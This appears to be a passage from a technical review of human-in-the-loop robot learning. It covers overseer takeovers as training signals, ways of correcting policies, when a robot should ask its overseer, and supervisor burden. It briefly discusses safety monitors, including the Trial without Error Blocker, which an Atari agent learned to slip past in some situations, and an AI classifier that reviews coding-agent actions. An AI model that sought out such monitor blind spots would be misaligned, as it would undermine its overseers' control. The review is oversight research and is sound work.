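In the five-step run, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, −1 and 0. If γ is 0.9, the discounted totals from each step onwards are −0.73, −0.81, −0.90, −1 and 0. Reinforcement learning therefore discourages all the actions leading up to the takeover, most strongly the one at step 4. If the policy finds an action at step 3 that avoids the takeover, it avoids the penalty, even if the overseer's action at step 5 was poor.

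RLIF can produce a policy much better than its overseer. Luo and colleagues tested it on a simulated walking task, where a score of 100 represents a good reference policy, with an overseer whose own actions scored about 20. RLIF reached 103, while HG-DAgger, which copies the overseer's actions, reached 12. When the overseer took over at random moments instead, RLIF reached only 19, so most of the useful information came from the timing of the takeovers.

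However, the simulated overseer decided when to intervene using a separate and much more accurate estimate of how well the robot was doing. This represents a person who can recognise a mistake but not correct it well. When the researchers made that estimate less accurate, the policies got worse. In their theory, DAgger's bound depends on how good the overseer's actions are, while RLIF's depends on the better of those actions and the standard by which the overseer judges the robot.

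Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a person supervising a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, the arm fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm every time. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth with 95% success.

### What silence means

In the five-step run, the overseer did nothing during steps 1 to 3. They may have approved, been looking elsewhere, or found the movement clumsy but not worth interrupting. The recording is the same in all three cases, so each method has to make an assumption.

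HG-DAgger trains only on the steps the person controls, so silence has no effect. Sirius copies steps 1 to 3, which treats silence as approval unless a takeover soon follows. RLIF gives these steps a reward of 0, the highest available. A robot that stands still would therefore get a perfect score if nobody interrupted it, and so would one whose mistakes nobody noticed. Adding a separate reward for finishing the task solves the first problem but not the second.

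A system can also ask for a clearer signal of approval. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, built a handle that lets a person push a robot arm while its policy keeps running. In a few runs, the person held the handle throughout and marked every step as a correction, even when the correction was zero. A zero in these runs is better evidence of approval, because the person was holding the handle and chose not to push. But the person must stay attentive for the whole run.

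### When overseers are inconsistent

Methods that learn from takeovers need people to intervene at meaningful moments. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent people are by showing two operators 100 videos of robot failures. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. If a takeover came that late, Sirius's two-second window would miss some of the bad steps before it, and the policy would copy them.

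GAINS gives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. For each action, it learns the range of possible total rewards, not just their average. While exploring, it samples several actions, averages the lower part of each one's range, and takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose GAINS has ten estimates for each of two ways to push a box, and averages the lowest seven. The first push has seven estimates of 9 and three of −1. The second has ten estimates of 5.5. The first has the better overall average, 6.0 against 5.5, but its lowest seven average only 4.7. GAINS therefore chooses the second push, which is less likely to cause a takeover.

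On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS reached more than 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. In a simulated task of arranging boxes, it reached 94%, and Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 44% over RLIF and 75% over Sirius. Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and training involved 28 more safety violations.

The simulated comparison may favour GAINS. People decided when to intervene, but trained networks supplied the corrective actions. For arranging boxes and straightening a rope, the two tasks where GAINS clearly did best, those networks were themselves trained with GAINS. The experiment also didn't compare consistent with inconsistent timing of interventions, so the improvement may come from a generally better learning method.

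### Which steps earned the success?

Adding a reward for success creates another problem. Suppose the overseer's rescue at step 5 earns a reward of 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the action at step 4 gets a credit of 0.9, even though that action was the mistake that made the rescue necessary.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, correct this with a method called PACT. It treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the policy's. (*OHP-RL* (2026) also interprets takeovers as preferences.) PACT works in four steps:

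1. **Find the bad stretch.** A network trained on demonstrations estimates how much of the task is complete. The stretch starts where this estimate is about to drop by more than 0.045 within four steps.
2. **Compare the two actions.** At the takeover, the system calculates max(Q(s, a_π) − Q(s, a_H), 0), where a_π is the policy's action, a_H is the person's, and Q is the system's estimate of an action's value.
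3. **Remove credit.** It subtracts this gap from the training targets for the bad stretch, in full at the end and by only 5% at the start.
4. **Move the policy.** A further loss, ‖a − a_H‖² + 1/(‖a − a_π‖² + ε), draws the policy's action a towards the person's and away from its own earlier choice. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

If the system assigns a value of 0.7 to the policy's action and 0.5 to the person's, it subtracts the difference, 0.2, from the last bad step. If the person's action already has the higher value, the system subtracts nothing.

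The loss in step 4 can push the policy past the person's choice. Suppose an action is a single number between −1 and 1, the person chose 0, and the policy chose 0.1. With a very small ε, this loss is lowest at about −0.93. The rest of the policy's training has to counteract this overshoot.

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five real tasks. HIL-SERL is a widely used method that also learns from demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own steps, but it doesn't treat the steps before a takeover differently. Average success was 82.5% with PACT and 58.0% with HIL-SERL, and the share of human-controlled steps was 32.3% with PACT and 47.1% with HIL-SERL. On a block-insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 80% without the loss in step 4, and 60% without the removal of credit. Removing credit from the right steps therefore seems to matter more than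 copying the correction.

### When old answers go stale

An overseer's correction is useful to the policy that needed it, but once the policy has improved, the recorded action may be worse than what the policy would do by itself. Copying it would then undo some of the progress.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, propose checking each stored action before copying it:

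a* = whichever of a_π and a_b has the higher Q(s, a)

Here a_b is the stored action, and training moves the policy towards a*. If the stored action is worth 0.6 and the policy's action is worth 0.8, the policy doesn't change. The policy can surpass the overseer only when its own exploration adds a better action to the store.

Wang and Wang report 99% success at inserting a real USB plug after 30 minutes of training, while HIL-SERL needed about five hours to reach 100%. These figures need confirmation because the success rates of all six methods on the real robot are identical to those in a simulated peg-insertion task, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Wang and Wang also hadn't yet tested the selection rule separately from the rest of the method.

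The rule depends on accurate values, and Wang and Wang estimate these from the recorded outcome of each run. As Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, point out, a successful rescue then raises the value of the mistakes before it. Their own method learns different things from three kinds of answer:

- **A brief correction** lowers the value of up to 10 of the robot's preceding actions, relative to a reference action learned from successful human runs.
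- **A takeover that finishes the task** does the same, and also adds a successful example from which to learn the reference.
- **A mark that the situation is unrecoverable** sets its value to the cost of failing at every remaining step.

ReF-HIL deals with stale answers by learning a region around the actions people have taken, which the researchers call a fence. Inside the fence, the policy follows its value estimates, with no penalty for differing from the person's action. Outside it, a penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference action. In a cable-routing task, the policy reached 90% success after about 70 minutes. It reached only 45% when the researchers also penalized differences from the reference action inside the fence. They ran each version once.

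The restriction can also make a policy perform worse. In a gear-assembly task, removing it raised success from 95% to 100% and roughly halved the time needed. Luo and colleagues suggest that the restriction helps little in tasks that require only small adjustments, especially when people's corrections are inconsistent.

| Method | Real-robot test | Success | HIL-SERL in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
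| PACT | Five tasks | 82.5% on average | 58.0% on average |
| Max-Q selective imitation | USB insertion | 99% after 30 minutes | 100% after about 5 hours |
| ReF-HIL | Five tasks | 96.3% on average | 5.0% on average |

These figures can't be used to rank the newer methods, because HIL-SERL's results vary too much from test to test. On insertion tasks alone, it succeeded 0% of the time in ReF-HIL's test, 73% in PACT's and 100% in Wang and Wang's. The robots, tasks and training times differed, and a method that needs five hours of training will look much worse if the test stops after one.

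Another remedy is to stop correcting. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the human overseer with automatic interventions that guide the robot back towards a single recorded demonstration. The system turns these interventions off after the first successful run with fewer than 10 of them, because the demonstration may not show the best way to do the task. It needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six real tasks, although the objects always started in the same positions.

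Discarding the oldest data is a less reliable remedy. Liu and colleagues tested five rules for limiting Sirius's memory to 500 runs, between 15% and 30% of what it had collected. Discarding the runs with the fewest interventions worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. None of the other four rules, including discarding the oldest runs first, matched keeping everything, so some early corrections evidently remain useful.

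### Correcting one case without damaging others

Retraining can change a policy's behaviour in every situation, so a correction for one situation may damage behaviour that already worked. Xu and colleagues compare two ways to retrain. Training again on all the data takes a lot of computation and requires the original demonstrations, and a few corrections may have little effect among them. Fine-tuning on the corrections alone takes less computation but can be unstable if they differ from the original data.

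A residual policy leaves the original one frozen and adds a small adjustment to its actions:

a = a_base + r

Researchers first trained residual policies mainly by trial and error. *Res-HIL* (2026) instead uses human interventions to find useful adjustments where the original policy fails.

Corrections cluster around a few difficult moments, so a residual policy trained only on them never learns when to do nothing and may make harmful adjustments elsewhere. Xu and colleagues therefore added the uncorrected steps to the training data with an adjustment of zero. They also sampled more often from the moments just after a correction began, since these show where the policy was going wrong and how to fix it.

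They collected 50 runs with corrections for each of two tasks, flipping up books on a shelf and fitting a belt onto pulleys, and tested each policy in 20 trials. The residual policy improved success by over 50% and did better than retraining or fine-tuning. But it also received readings from a force sensor, which the original policy couldn't use, so some of the improvement may have come from those readings.

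*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) limits the adjustment further. Its method, ARC, uses 8 to 10 corrected runs per task to learn when a person would intervene and in which directions they would move the arm's joints. A gate turns the adjustment on only when an intervention seems imminent. The robot then practises alone, and reinforcement learning chooses the adjustment within those directions. The table shows successes out of 12 on a real robot.

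| Task | Original policy | Copying the corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying the corrections made tray stacking worse. A movement that helps in one position may knock something over in another, and imitation doesn't take the outcome into account. But ARC had two rounds of practice that the copying method didn't, so some of its advantage may come from the extra experience.

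Singh and colleagues also found an example of skewed data. They trained one version of the gate on states during a correction, when the person had already begun to move the arm. It never turned on in 10 runs without a person, because the robot never reached such states by itself. A gate trained on the five steps before each correction turned on in all 10, but it missed 19 of 36 corrections in held-out marker runs.

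### Storing corrections in a memory

A system can also leave the policy unchanged and store each correction with an encoding of the situation. When a similar situation arises, the policy retrieves the correction and uses it as additional input. R2-VLA does something like this when it adds the expert's corrections to its stored demonstrations. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can reuse experience held in memory without changing its parameters, whereas new parameters need validation before release. A correction can therefore take effect at once, and an overseer can delete it if it is wrong.

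Most research on robot memory concerns the robot's own history rather than people's corrections. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026), for example, includes a test in which a robot has six attempts to push an object into a target area and can draw on its earlier attempts. *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) points out that such systems can use only the records they selected and had room to store.

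A wrong record can badly hurt a policy's performance. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) replaced the memories of robot policies with history from runs that had the opposite target. Each policy then failed in all 48 runs, going for the wrong target every time. In a separate test, a memory fault reduced successes from 26 to 6 in 36 runs, and restoring the correct records raised them to 20.

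A stale correction could mislead a policy in the same way, for example if someone has moved the shelf it refers to. A correction about plastic cups could also mislead the policy if the robot retrieves it when picking up a glass, because the robot's encoding doesn't distinguish the two.

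## When is a question worth what it costs?

Every correction in a robot's memory took some of an overseer's time. Under decision theory, the robot should ask a question when the expected gain from the answer is greater than the value of the time it takes. Suppose a failure would be a loss of 100, and a question takes overseer time worth 5 in the same unit. If the robot estimates a 10% chance of failure and an answer would cut this to 1%, the expected gain is 100 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 9, so the robot should ask. If the chance of failure starts at 4%, the gain is only 100 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 3, and the robot should act without asking.

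Here, asking is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 6%. This threshold comes from the costs, not from a target failure rate, and would drop to 3.5% if failure cost 200.

The gain also depends on how good the answers are. An overseer who catches only half of the failures would cut the chance of a failure from 10% to 5%, and the gain of 5 would barely outweigh the burden of asking. Approval fatigue makes later answers worse, so that burden can include more than the time it takes to answer.

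### Estimating what an answer would gain

An answer has value only if it could change what the policy does. The value of information is therefore the value of the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the value of the best action now:

gain = Σ P(answer) · maxₐ V(a | answer) − maxₐ V(a)

A self-driving car is stuck behind a slow lorry, and its owner is equally likely to be impatient or cautious. Overtaking is worth 10 to an impatient owner and 0 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 to an impatient owner and 8 to a cautious one. Without asking, the car should slow down, since that is worth 6 on average and overtaking is worth 5. If it asks, it can overtake for an impatient owner and slow down for a cautious one, which is worth (10 + 8)/2 = 9 on average. Asking therefore gains 3. If slowing down were better for both kinds of owner, asking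 would gain nothing, even though the car would be just as unsure which kind it had.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), tested this calculation against Active Sampling, a method that queries the state where the right action is most uncertain. Their system has a model of how its actions change the world but isn't given the operator's reward function, so it assigns a probability to each of many possible ones. It can ask the operator what they would do in a given state. For each possible answer, it updates its probabilities, finds the new best policy, and calculates how much more reward that policy would earn from the current state than the old policy.

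The first test used a grid of 441 squares with 2,500 possible reward functions. When the discount factor γ was 0.2, so that only the next few steps mattered, the value method did much better than Active Sampling. Active Sampling was about as good as choosing questions at random, because it selected questions about distant squares whose rewards hardly counted. At 0.99, Active Sampling was ahead after the fourth and fifth questions. At 0.999, the value method led again. An agent that gives weight to the distant future spends nearly all of that future near its goal, so the value method selected questions about the best place to settle and ignored small losses on the way there.

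The value method can miss questions worth asking because it evaluates each one as if it were the last. Suppose a robot has a reliable route worth 5 and a shortcut worth 10 if two doors are both open, and 0 otherwise. Each door is open half the time. Learning that one door is open raises the shortcut's expected value only to 5, the same as the reliable route, so asking about either door alone gains nothing. Asking about both gains 1.25, because a quarter of the time both are open and the robot earns 5 more. If each question costs 0.5 and the robot asks about the second door only when the first is open, the average cost is 0.75. The pair is therefore worth asking, but a system that judges one question at a time would ask neither. Ijju (2023), in *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying*, treats each question as an action in a decision problem of its own, which would let a system plan several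 questions ahead. Cohn and colleagues consider the full calculation intractable.

Even the one-question version takes a lot of computation. In a driving simulation, Active Sampling evaluated a question about 200 times faster than the value method, so it could search many more candidates. The value method outperformed Active Sampling only when it had at least three seconds per choice. When time was limited, the best approach was to use Active Sampling to rank 16 random candidates and then estimate the value of the top few. The "operator" in all these tests was a program, so Cohn and colleagues didn't measure how much time or effort a person would need to answer the questions.

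A later method makes the calculation while the robot is working. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) trained a policy on many versions of a task, each with its own estimates of how good every action is. During use, the robot keeps a probability for each version and asks the person to choose between two actions when the best available question has an expected gain above a threshold c.

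The formula they print for this gain can't be the one they used. It picks the best action separately for each version of the task and then averages, as if the robot already knew which version it was in. In the lorry example, this gives 9 with or without the question, so the gain is zero, and the two values are equal for every other question too. Their description in words matches the formula above, which averages first and then picks the best action.

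They tested the method with 22 people, whose preferred lane and speed a simulated car had to learn.

| Rule for asking | Questions | Repeats of the same question | Difference from preferred speed | Rating for asking at important points (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 8.2 | 0 | 7.9% | 5.3 |
| Uncertainty | 10.3 | 8.5 | 14.7% | 4.0 |
| Random | 8.8 | 1.0 | 11.3% | 4.2 |

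Most of the uncertainty rule's questions were repeats. It asked whenever the value of the best action was very uncertain, and an answer that picks one of two actions may not reduce that uncertainty. A rule based on gain gives no reason to repeat a question whose answer didn't help. Participants' other ratings also favoured the value method, but its lead over the uncertainty rule was statistically significant only in the rating for asking at important points.

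Myers and colleagues chose c to produce the number of questions they wanted, so it works as a query budget. The method doesn't measure how much a question burdens the driver, and it assumes an immediate answer, which is optimistic in traffic.

### What a question costs the overseer

Hoque and colleagues define supervisor burden, a measure of this cost for systems that hand over control:

B = C × (L + I)

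C is the expected number of switches to human control in an episode, L is the delay from each switch to human control and back, and I is the number of actions the person takes per intervention. L and I are both in time steps, with one action per step.

In the ring-and-peg experiment, ThriftyDAgger, which asks in novel or risky states, averaged 0.88 switches and 43.6 human actions per successful training episode. LazyDAgger averaged 1.46 switches and 13.2 actions. If each switch takes the human L time steps, the total burdens are 0.88L + 43.6 and 1.46L + 13.2, since the action counts already cover all the interventions in an episode. ThriftyDAgger therefore has the lower burden only if a switch takes more than about 52 time steps. Participants in a later user study took about two seconds per action, and at that pace 52 steps would last a little under two minutes. Someone who has to leave demanding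 work and then find their place again might lose that much time, but someone already watching the robot would not.

Counting every training episode instead of only the successful ones removes even this advantage. ThriftyDAgger then had 84 interventions and 4,153 human actions, compared with 82 and 996 for LazyDAgger, so its total burden on the human was larger no matter how much each switch added. But its training runs succeeded more often, 76 times compared with 37. If a completed run is useful in itself, as in a warehouse where robots learn on the job, the fair measure is the total burden divided by the number of successes. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden when a switch takes more effort than about 25 human actions.

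The comparison also depends on how well the finished policies perform, not just on burden. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 unaided attempts and LazyDAgger's in 48, but ThriftyDAgger's training took 3,157 more human actions. If a person needs 10 actions to correct each later failure, ThriftyDAgger's policy saves 2.5 actions per attempt on average and makes up for the extra training after about 1,260 attempts. The extra questions are worth asking for a robot that will do the task every day for years, but not for one that will do it a hundred times.

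The user study tested a situation where switching should matter more. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the ring-and-peg task for 350 time steps per method. Between requests, they played a memory game that involved matching pairs of cards. With HG-DAgger, where the person decides when to step in, they watched all three robots and didn't play.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed by the robots | Pairs found | Average robot idle time (steps) |
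|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

ThriftyDAgger had both the fewest interventions and the fewest human actions, so here it placed the least burden on people, however much effort each switch took. The robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs. Participants rated SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger as more demanding and frustrating than the other two. They felt that SafeDAgger kept asking for help in very similar states, and found it hard to track three robots at once with HG-DAgger.

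The study also shows that the burden formula leaves out the time other robots may spend in the queue while a person helps one, and the work of watching. By the formula, HG-DAgger was less of a burden than LazyDAgger unless each switch added more than about 36 steps. But HG-DAgger's participants had to pay attention for the whole session, 793 seconds on average, and could do nothing else. The simulator also paused until the person pressed a key, so no robot got into trouble while its overseer was reaching for the controls.

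### When every action needs checking

If any mistake is unacceptable, it is safest for a person to check every action. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, studied how long the person would have to keep checking. In their scheme, the person watches a reinforcement learning agent, blocks any catastrophic action, substitutes a safe one and gives the agent a penalty. They then train a classifier, the Blocker, on the record of what the person blocked, and it takes over the checking permanently.

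They tried this on three Atari games, slowed down so that a person could keep up. The catastrophes to avoid were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A person checked every frame for 4.5 hours, and the Blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent found situations that the Blocker misjudged.

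Penalties alone didn't work as well, because an agent that was heavily penalized for each catastrophe but never blocked kept causing them. In Pong, it gradually forgot to avoid them and had to cause more to relearn this. Someone or something therefore has to keep checking after training, and a Blocker can do this without taking more of a person's time. The Pong Blocker also worked for other agents, including one that had learned to seek out the catastrophe, so the human effort of training it could be shared across many projects.

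The difficulty is the time it takes to train a Blocker when catastrophes are rare. If the Blocker needs n examples of catastrophic actions, a person takes t seconds to check each action, and a share ρ of the actions are catastrophic, the total time is

n × t / ρ

If each check takes one second and one action in 100 is catastrophic, finding 500 examples of catastrophic actions takes 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. If only one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, it takes about 13,900 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of the scheme would take years of human time in other Atari games.

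Such checking can be justified by the harm it prevents and still be impractical. In the second case, a person prevents one catastrophe for every 28 hours of checking, which is well worth the time if the catastrophe is a death or a destroyed factory. But an agent may need 100 million steps of training, and checking each one for a second would take more than three years without a break. Asking only about suspicious actions would save most of this time, but the system would need to recognize dangerous actions, and learning to do that takes the rare examples it doesn't have.

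The general approach has become common since 2017. The classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions does a similar job to the Blocker, but it is a language model that follows written rules, so it doesn't need thousands of hours of examples. In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an agent, trained alongside the robot's policy, that learns when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand control back. A person can still take over as a last resort.

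### A decision now or many decisions later

In the example at the start of this section, a question about one action cost 5 and its answer was worth 9, for a net gain of 4. Suppose the robot could instead ask whether a group of objects in its representation belongs together. This question costs 20 because the overseer has to look at several examples. The answer would reduce the chance of failure by two percentage points in each of the next 50 decisions that involve those objects. If a failure still costs 100, the answer is worth 50 × 0.02 × 100 = 100, for a net gain of 80.

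A question about the representation is worth asking if the answer affects more than 10 later decisions. But the answer does not prevent immediate harm, so a question about an action in progress still has to come first.

The estimate of 100 also holds only if the group is faulty. If only one group in ten is, the average gain is 10 and the question isn't worth its cost of 20. The robot would need some reason to suspect the group, such as several refusals involving objects from it. An answer about an action can also be useful later if the system trains on it, but how useful depends on how well the policy can tell which other situations are similar.

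People seem to favour general questions when they are learning. Cakmak and Thomaz's *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (2012) distinguishes three types. A label query asks whether something the robot shows is right, a demonstration query asks the person to perform the skill, and a feature query asks whether some aspect of the task matters, such as whether it is fine to pour salt from any height. Cakmak first had volunteers act as a robot learning a simple task, and about 82% of the volunteers' questions were feature queries, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*. Other people then taught a real robot that asked all three types. Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, reports that 72% of these people considered the feature queries the smartest.

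A question that sounds smart may not be the one that teaches the robot most or takes the least effort to answer. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), Cakmak and colleagues found that people considered a robot more intelligent and easier to teach when it asked questions. But *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* notes that the same line of research found that people disliked a robot that asked constantly.

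### Choosing among types of question

Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova, in *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, tested how much the type of question affects learning. Their robot learned to recognise four kinds of object for preparing a lunch: main dishes, snacks, fruit and drinks. It could request an example of a category, ask for the label of an object in view, or ask once which of its 90 sensor features were relevant. To compare these, it scored its state of knowledge as

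U = w₁ × separation + w₂ × balance

Separation is the difference between a classifier's confidence in the most likely and least likely example of a category, averaged over categories. Balance is the number of examples in the smallest category divided by the number in the largest. The robot calculated the expected U for each question over its possible answers, and asked the question with the highest expected U only if that was above the current U.

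Asking about features helped most. In the easier of two tasks, robots that did so at the start learned the categories in about 20 questions, while robots that asked only for examples or only for labels took about 40. A robot that chose question types at random improved sharply as soon as it asked about features. This is good evidence for asking about the representation early, at least when the teacher knows which features matter. The teacher in these experiments was one of the researchers and knew the features well.

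Not asking at every step also helped. In a kitchen scene that changed only every 20 steps, Bullard and colleagues' robot spread its questions over 374 steps, asking mostly just after something had changed. The other robots used up their 60 questions in 60 steps, many of them on near-identical views. After 50 questions, Bullard and colleagues' robot was significantly more accurate than any of the others.

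But the robot's rule ignores how much time and effort each question takes the teacher. In the slowly changing kitchen, 52% of its questions were requests for an example, compared with 13% for robots that followed a fixed order, and Bullard and colleagues acknowledge that such requests often take more time and effort. If an example would raise U by 0.05 and take a minute, while a label would raise it by 0.03 and take five seconds, the rule picks the example, even though the label would raise U more than seven times as fast.

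In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) account for the time a person takes to answer by choosing the question with the most expected information per second. They trained a classifier to tell words with positive associations from words with negative ones. A person could label a single word, pick the most positive or most negative of several words and label it, or rank several words and mark where the positive ones end. The researchers timed dozens of people on the two longer types of question, then simulated the answers from existing ratings of each word.

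| Question | Most information per answer | Time per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four words | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking took the fewest questions, but picking one word took slightly less time overall. A system that minimized only the number of questions would have chosen ranking and used more of the person's time. But the best choice is sensitive to small details. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues calculated that ranking 10 words at once would be most efficient with the timings they measured, while picking one of two would be most efficient with other plausible timings. A different screen layout could be enough to change the best choice, so a developer should measure response times with the interface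 people will use.

Information per second still gives equal weight to every uncertainty about the classifier, as Active Sampling did with distant squares, even though some are more valuable to resolve than others. A robot would also need a measure of how serious each mistake would be.

### Adding a price to the reward

Another way to account for cost is to subtract it from the robot's reward during training. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a method called SPARQ:

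reward = r + λf − cq

Here r is the ordinary reward, f is the overseer's feedback, λ is its weight, c is the penalty for asking a question, and q is 1 if the robot asks and 0 otherwise. The robot asks when its progress has worsened by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It can ask only a fixed number of questions and must wait after each one before asking again.

They tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that learned to pick up a cube, with a price of 0.05 per question.

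| Rule for asking | Success rate | Questions per success | Return after subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0 | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 0.66 | 192.4 |
| Always | 100% | 1.33 | 198.4 |

SPARQ asked half as many questions as always asking, but always asking still scored best on the researchers' own measure because each question cost almost nothing. If the returns are averages per run, a question would have to cost about 9 before SPARQ scored better than always asking. Asking at random did slightly better than SPARQ with slightly fewer questions, which Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute to the simplicity of the task.

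SPARQ's penalty for asking also has no effect on when the robot asks, since a fixed rule about progress decides that. It affects only what the robot learns about its actions. When the robot asks, it carries out the overseer's action and records the reward minus the penalty, so the right action looks slightly worse than it was. This hardly matters at 0.05, but with a much larger penalty the robot could learn to avoid the actions its overseer recommends, unless the feedback term made up for it. A designer who wants the penalty to influence questions has to include it in the rule that chooses them, as Cohn and colleagues' approach allows.

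### When the policy estimates its own risk

All of these calculations have the same weakness because they use the policy's own estimates to decide whether to check the policy. Suppose a robot can't tell a glass from a plastic cup and estimates a 2% chance of failure, when the true chance is 70%. If an answer would reduce the chance of failure to 1%, the robot calculates a gain of 1 percentage point and doesn't ask, although the true gain is 69 points.

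All the methods above depend on such estimates. Cohn and colleagues' system considers only the reward functions on its list, and Myers and colleagues' robot considers only versions of the task it has trained on. If the person wants something outside those options, neither can calculate the value of finding that out. Bullard and colleagues' score is higher when a classifier is more confident, whether or not the classifier is right.

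This is a serious objection to using the formula to decide that no more questions are needed. It matters less for ranking the risks a system already recognises, because estimates that are all too low by a similar factor still put the questions in the right order. An engineer who thinks the estimates could be three times too low can also lower the asking threshold from 6% to 2% and accept the extra questions.

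People can set the cost of a failure and measure the cost of a question, so the policy doesn't have to supply every number. When failure is costly enough, the policy's estimate of the chance of failure hardly matters. If a failure costs 100,000, a question costs 5 and an answer prevents nine failures in ten, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above about 1 in 18,000. Few policies can be shown to have a lower risk than that, so the rule amounts to always asking. This is a good reason for the fixed lists of irreversible actions that software agents use.

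For less serious failures, the overseer can check some decisions at random, including ones the policy is sure about. If 300 random decisions contain no mistakes, the true error rate is below 1% with about 95% confidence. At 5 each, these checks cost 1,500, as much as 15 failures, which is reasonable for a robot that will make many thousands of similar decisions. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks, so ruling out rare disasters this way takes as much human effort as finding them did in *Trial without Error*.

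Random checks may also miss a fault that affects only a few objects. A question about the representation could reveal it, but a robot that confuses two objects will underestimate how useful that question would be. It is safer to ask such questions at set points, such as whenever new products arrive in the warehouse, however confident the robot is.

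## Does choosing the questions beat asking at random?

Asking at random is the natural baseline for any method that chooses its questions. It needs almost no computation and no estimate of the policy's uncertainty, and a random sample contains situations in roughly the proportions in which they occur. A selection method has to beat random asking by enough to justify the extra work.

Comparing a system that asks questions with one that never asks shows only that feedback helps, so testing the choice of questions also requires a comparison with random ones. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) makes both comparisons, using a program trained to give insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. After each run, the program requested feedback on some of its actions, chosen either at random or because it was most uncertain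 whether they were the best ones. The table gives the share of training time that a patient's blood glucose was in the target range.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Choosing the actions helped all three patients, but random feedback alone produced 70% to 80% of the total improvement.

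A fair comparison also holds the overseer's total effort equal, because the same number of questions can take different amounts of effort. In *Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou and Eiben, 2024), 18 people used a joystick to teach a simulated agent to reach a goal. Each person gave 60 demonstrations, or the equivalent number of steps, under each of three methods. In the first, called EARLY, the agent found the recent run in which its value estimates had been least consistent and requested a complete demonstration from the same starting position. In the second, people chose the starting positions. In the third, the agent interrupted its own runs to request a few steps at a time. EARLY took less than half as much of people's time as the second method and less than a third as much as the last.

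The agent also learned fastest with EARLY. But EARLY used a different learning algorithm from the method in which people chose, and Hou and Eiben didn't test a version of EARLY that requested demonstrations from random positions. The study therefore shows that a well-designed request can save people time, but not that the choice of question caused the saving.

### Bounds and simulations in favour

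Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, studied a system that first explores without any reward and then asks a person whether some of the recorded actions were good or bad. It picks the action with the highest score:

b(z) = max |f(z) − f′(z)|

Here z is a situation and the action taken in it, and f(z) is a model's estimate of the probability that the person will answer "good". The maximum is over all pairs of models, f and f′, that nearly agree on the questions already chosen. A high score means that answers to those questions would still leave the answer for z uncertain. The score doesn't depend on the person's answers, so the system can choose all its questions in advance and ask them in one sitting.

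In a small simulation, the system needed about 70 queries to learn a policy within 0.02 of the best possible, compared with about 200 for a system that didn't select its queries. Kong and Yang also proved that, ignoring logarithms, the number of queries grows no faster than

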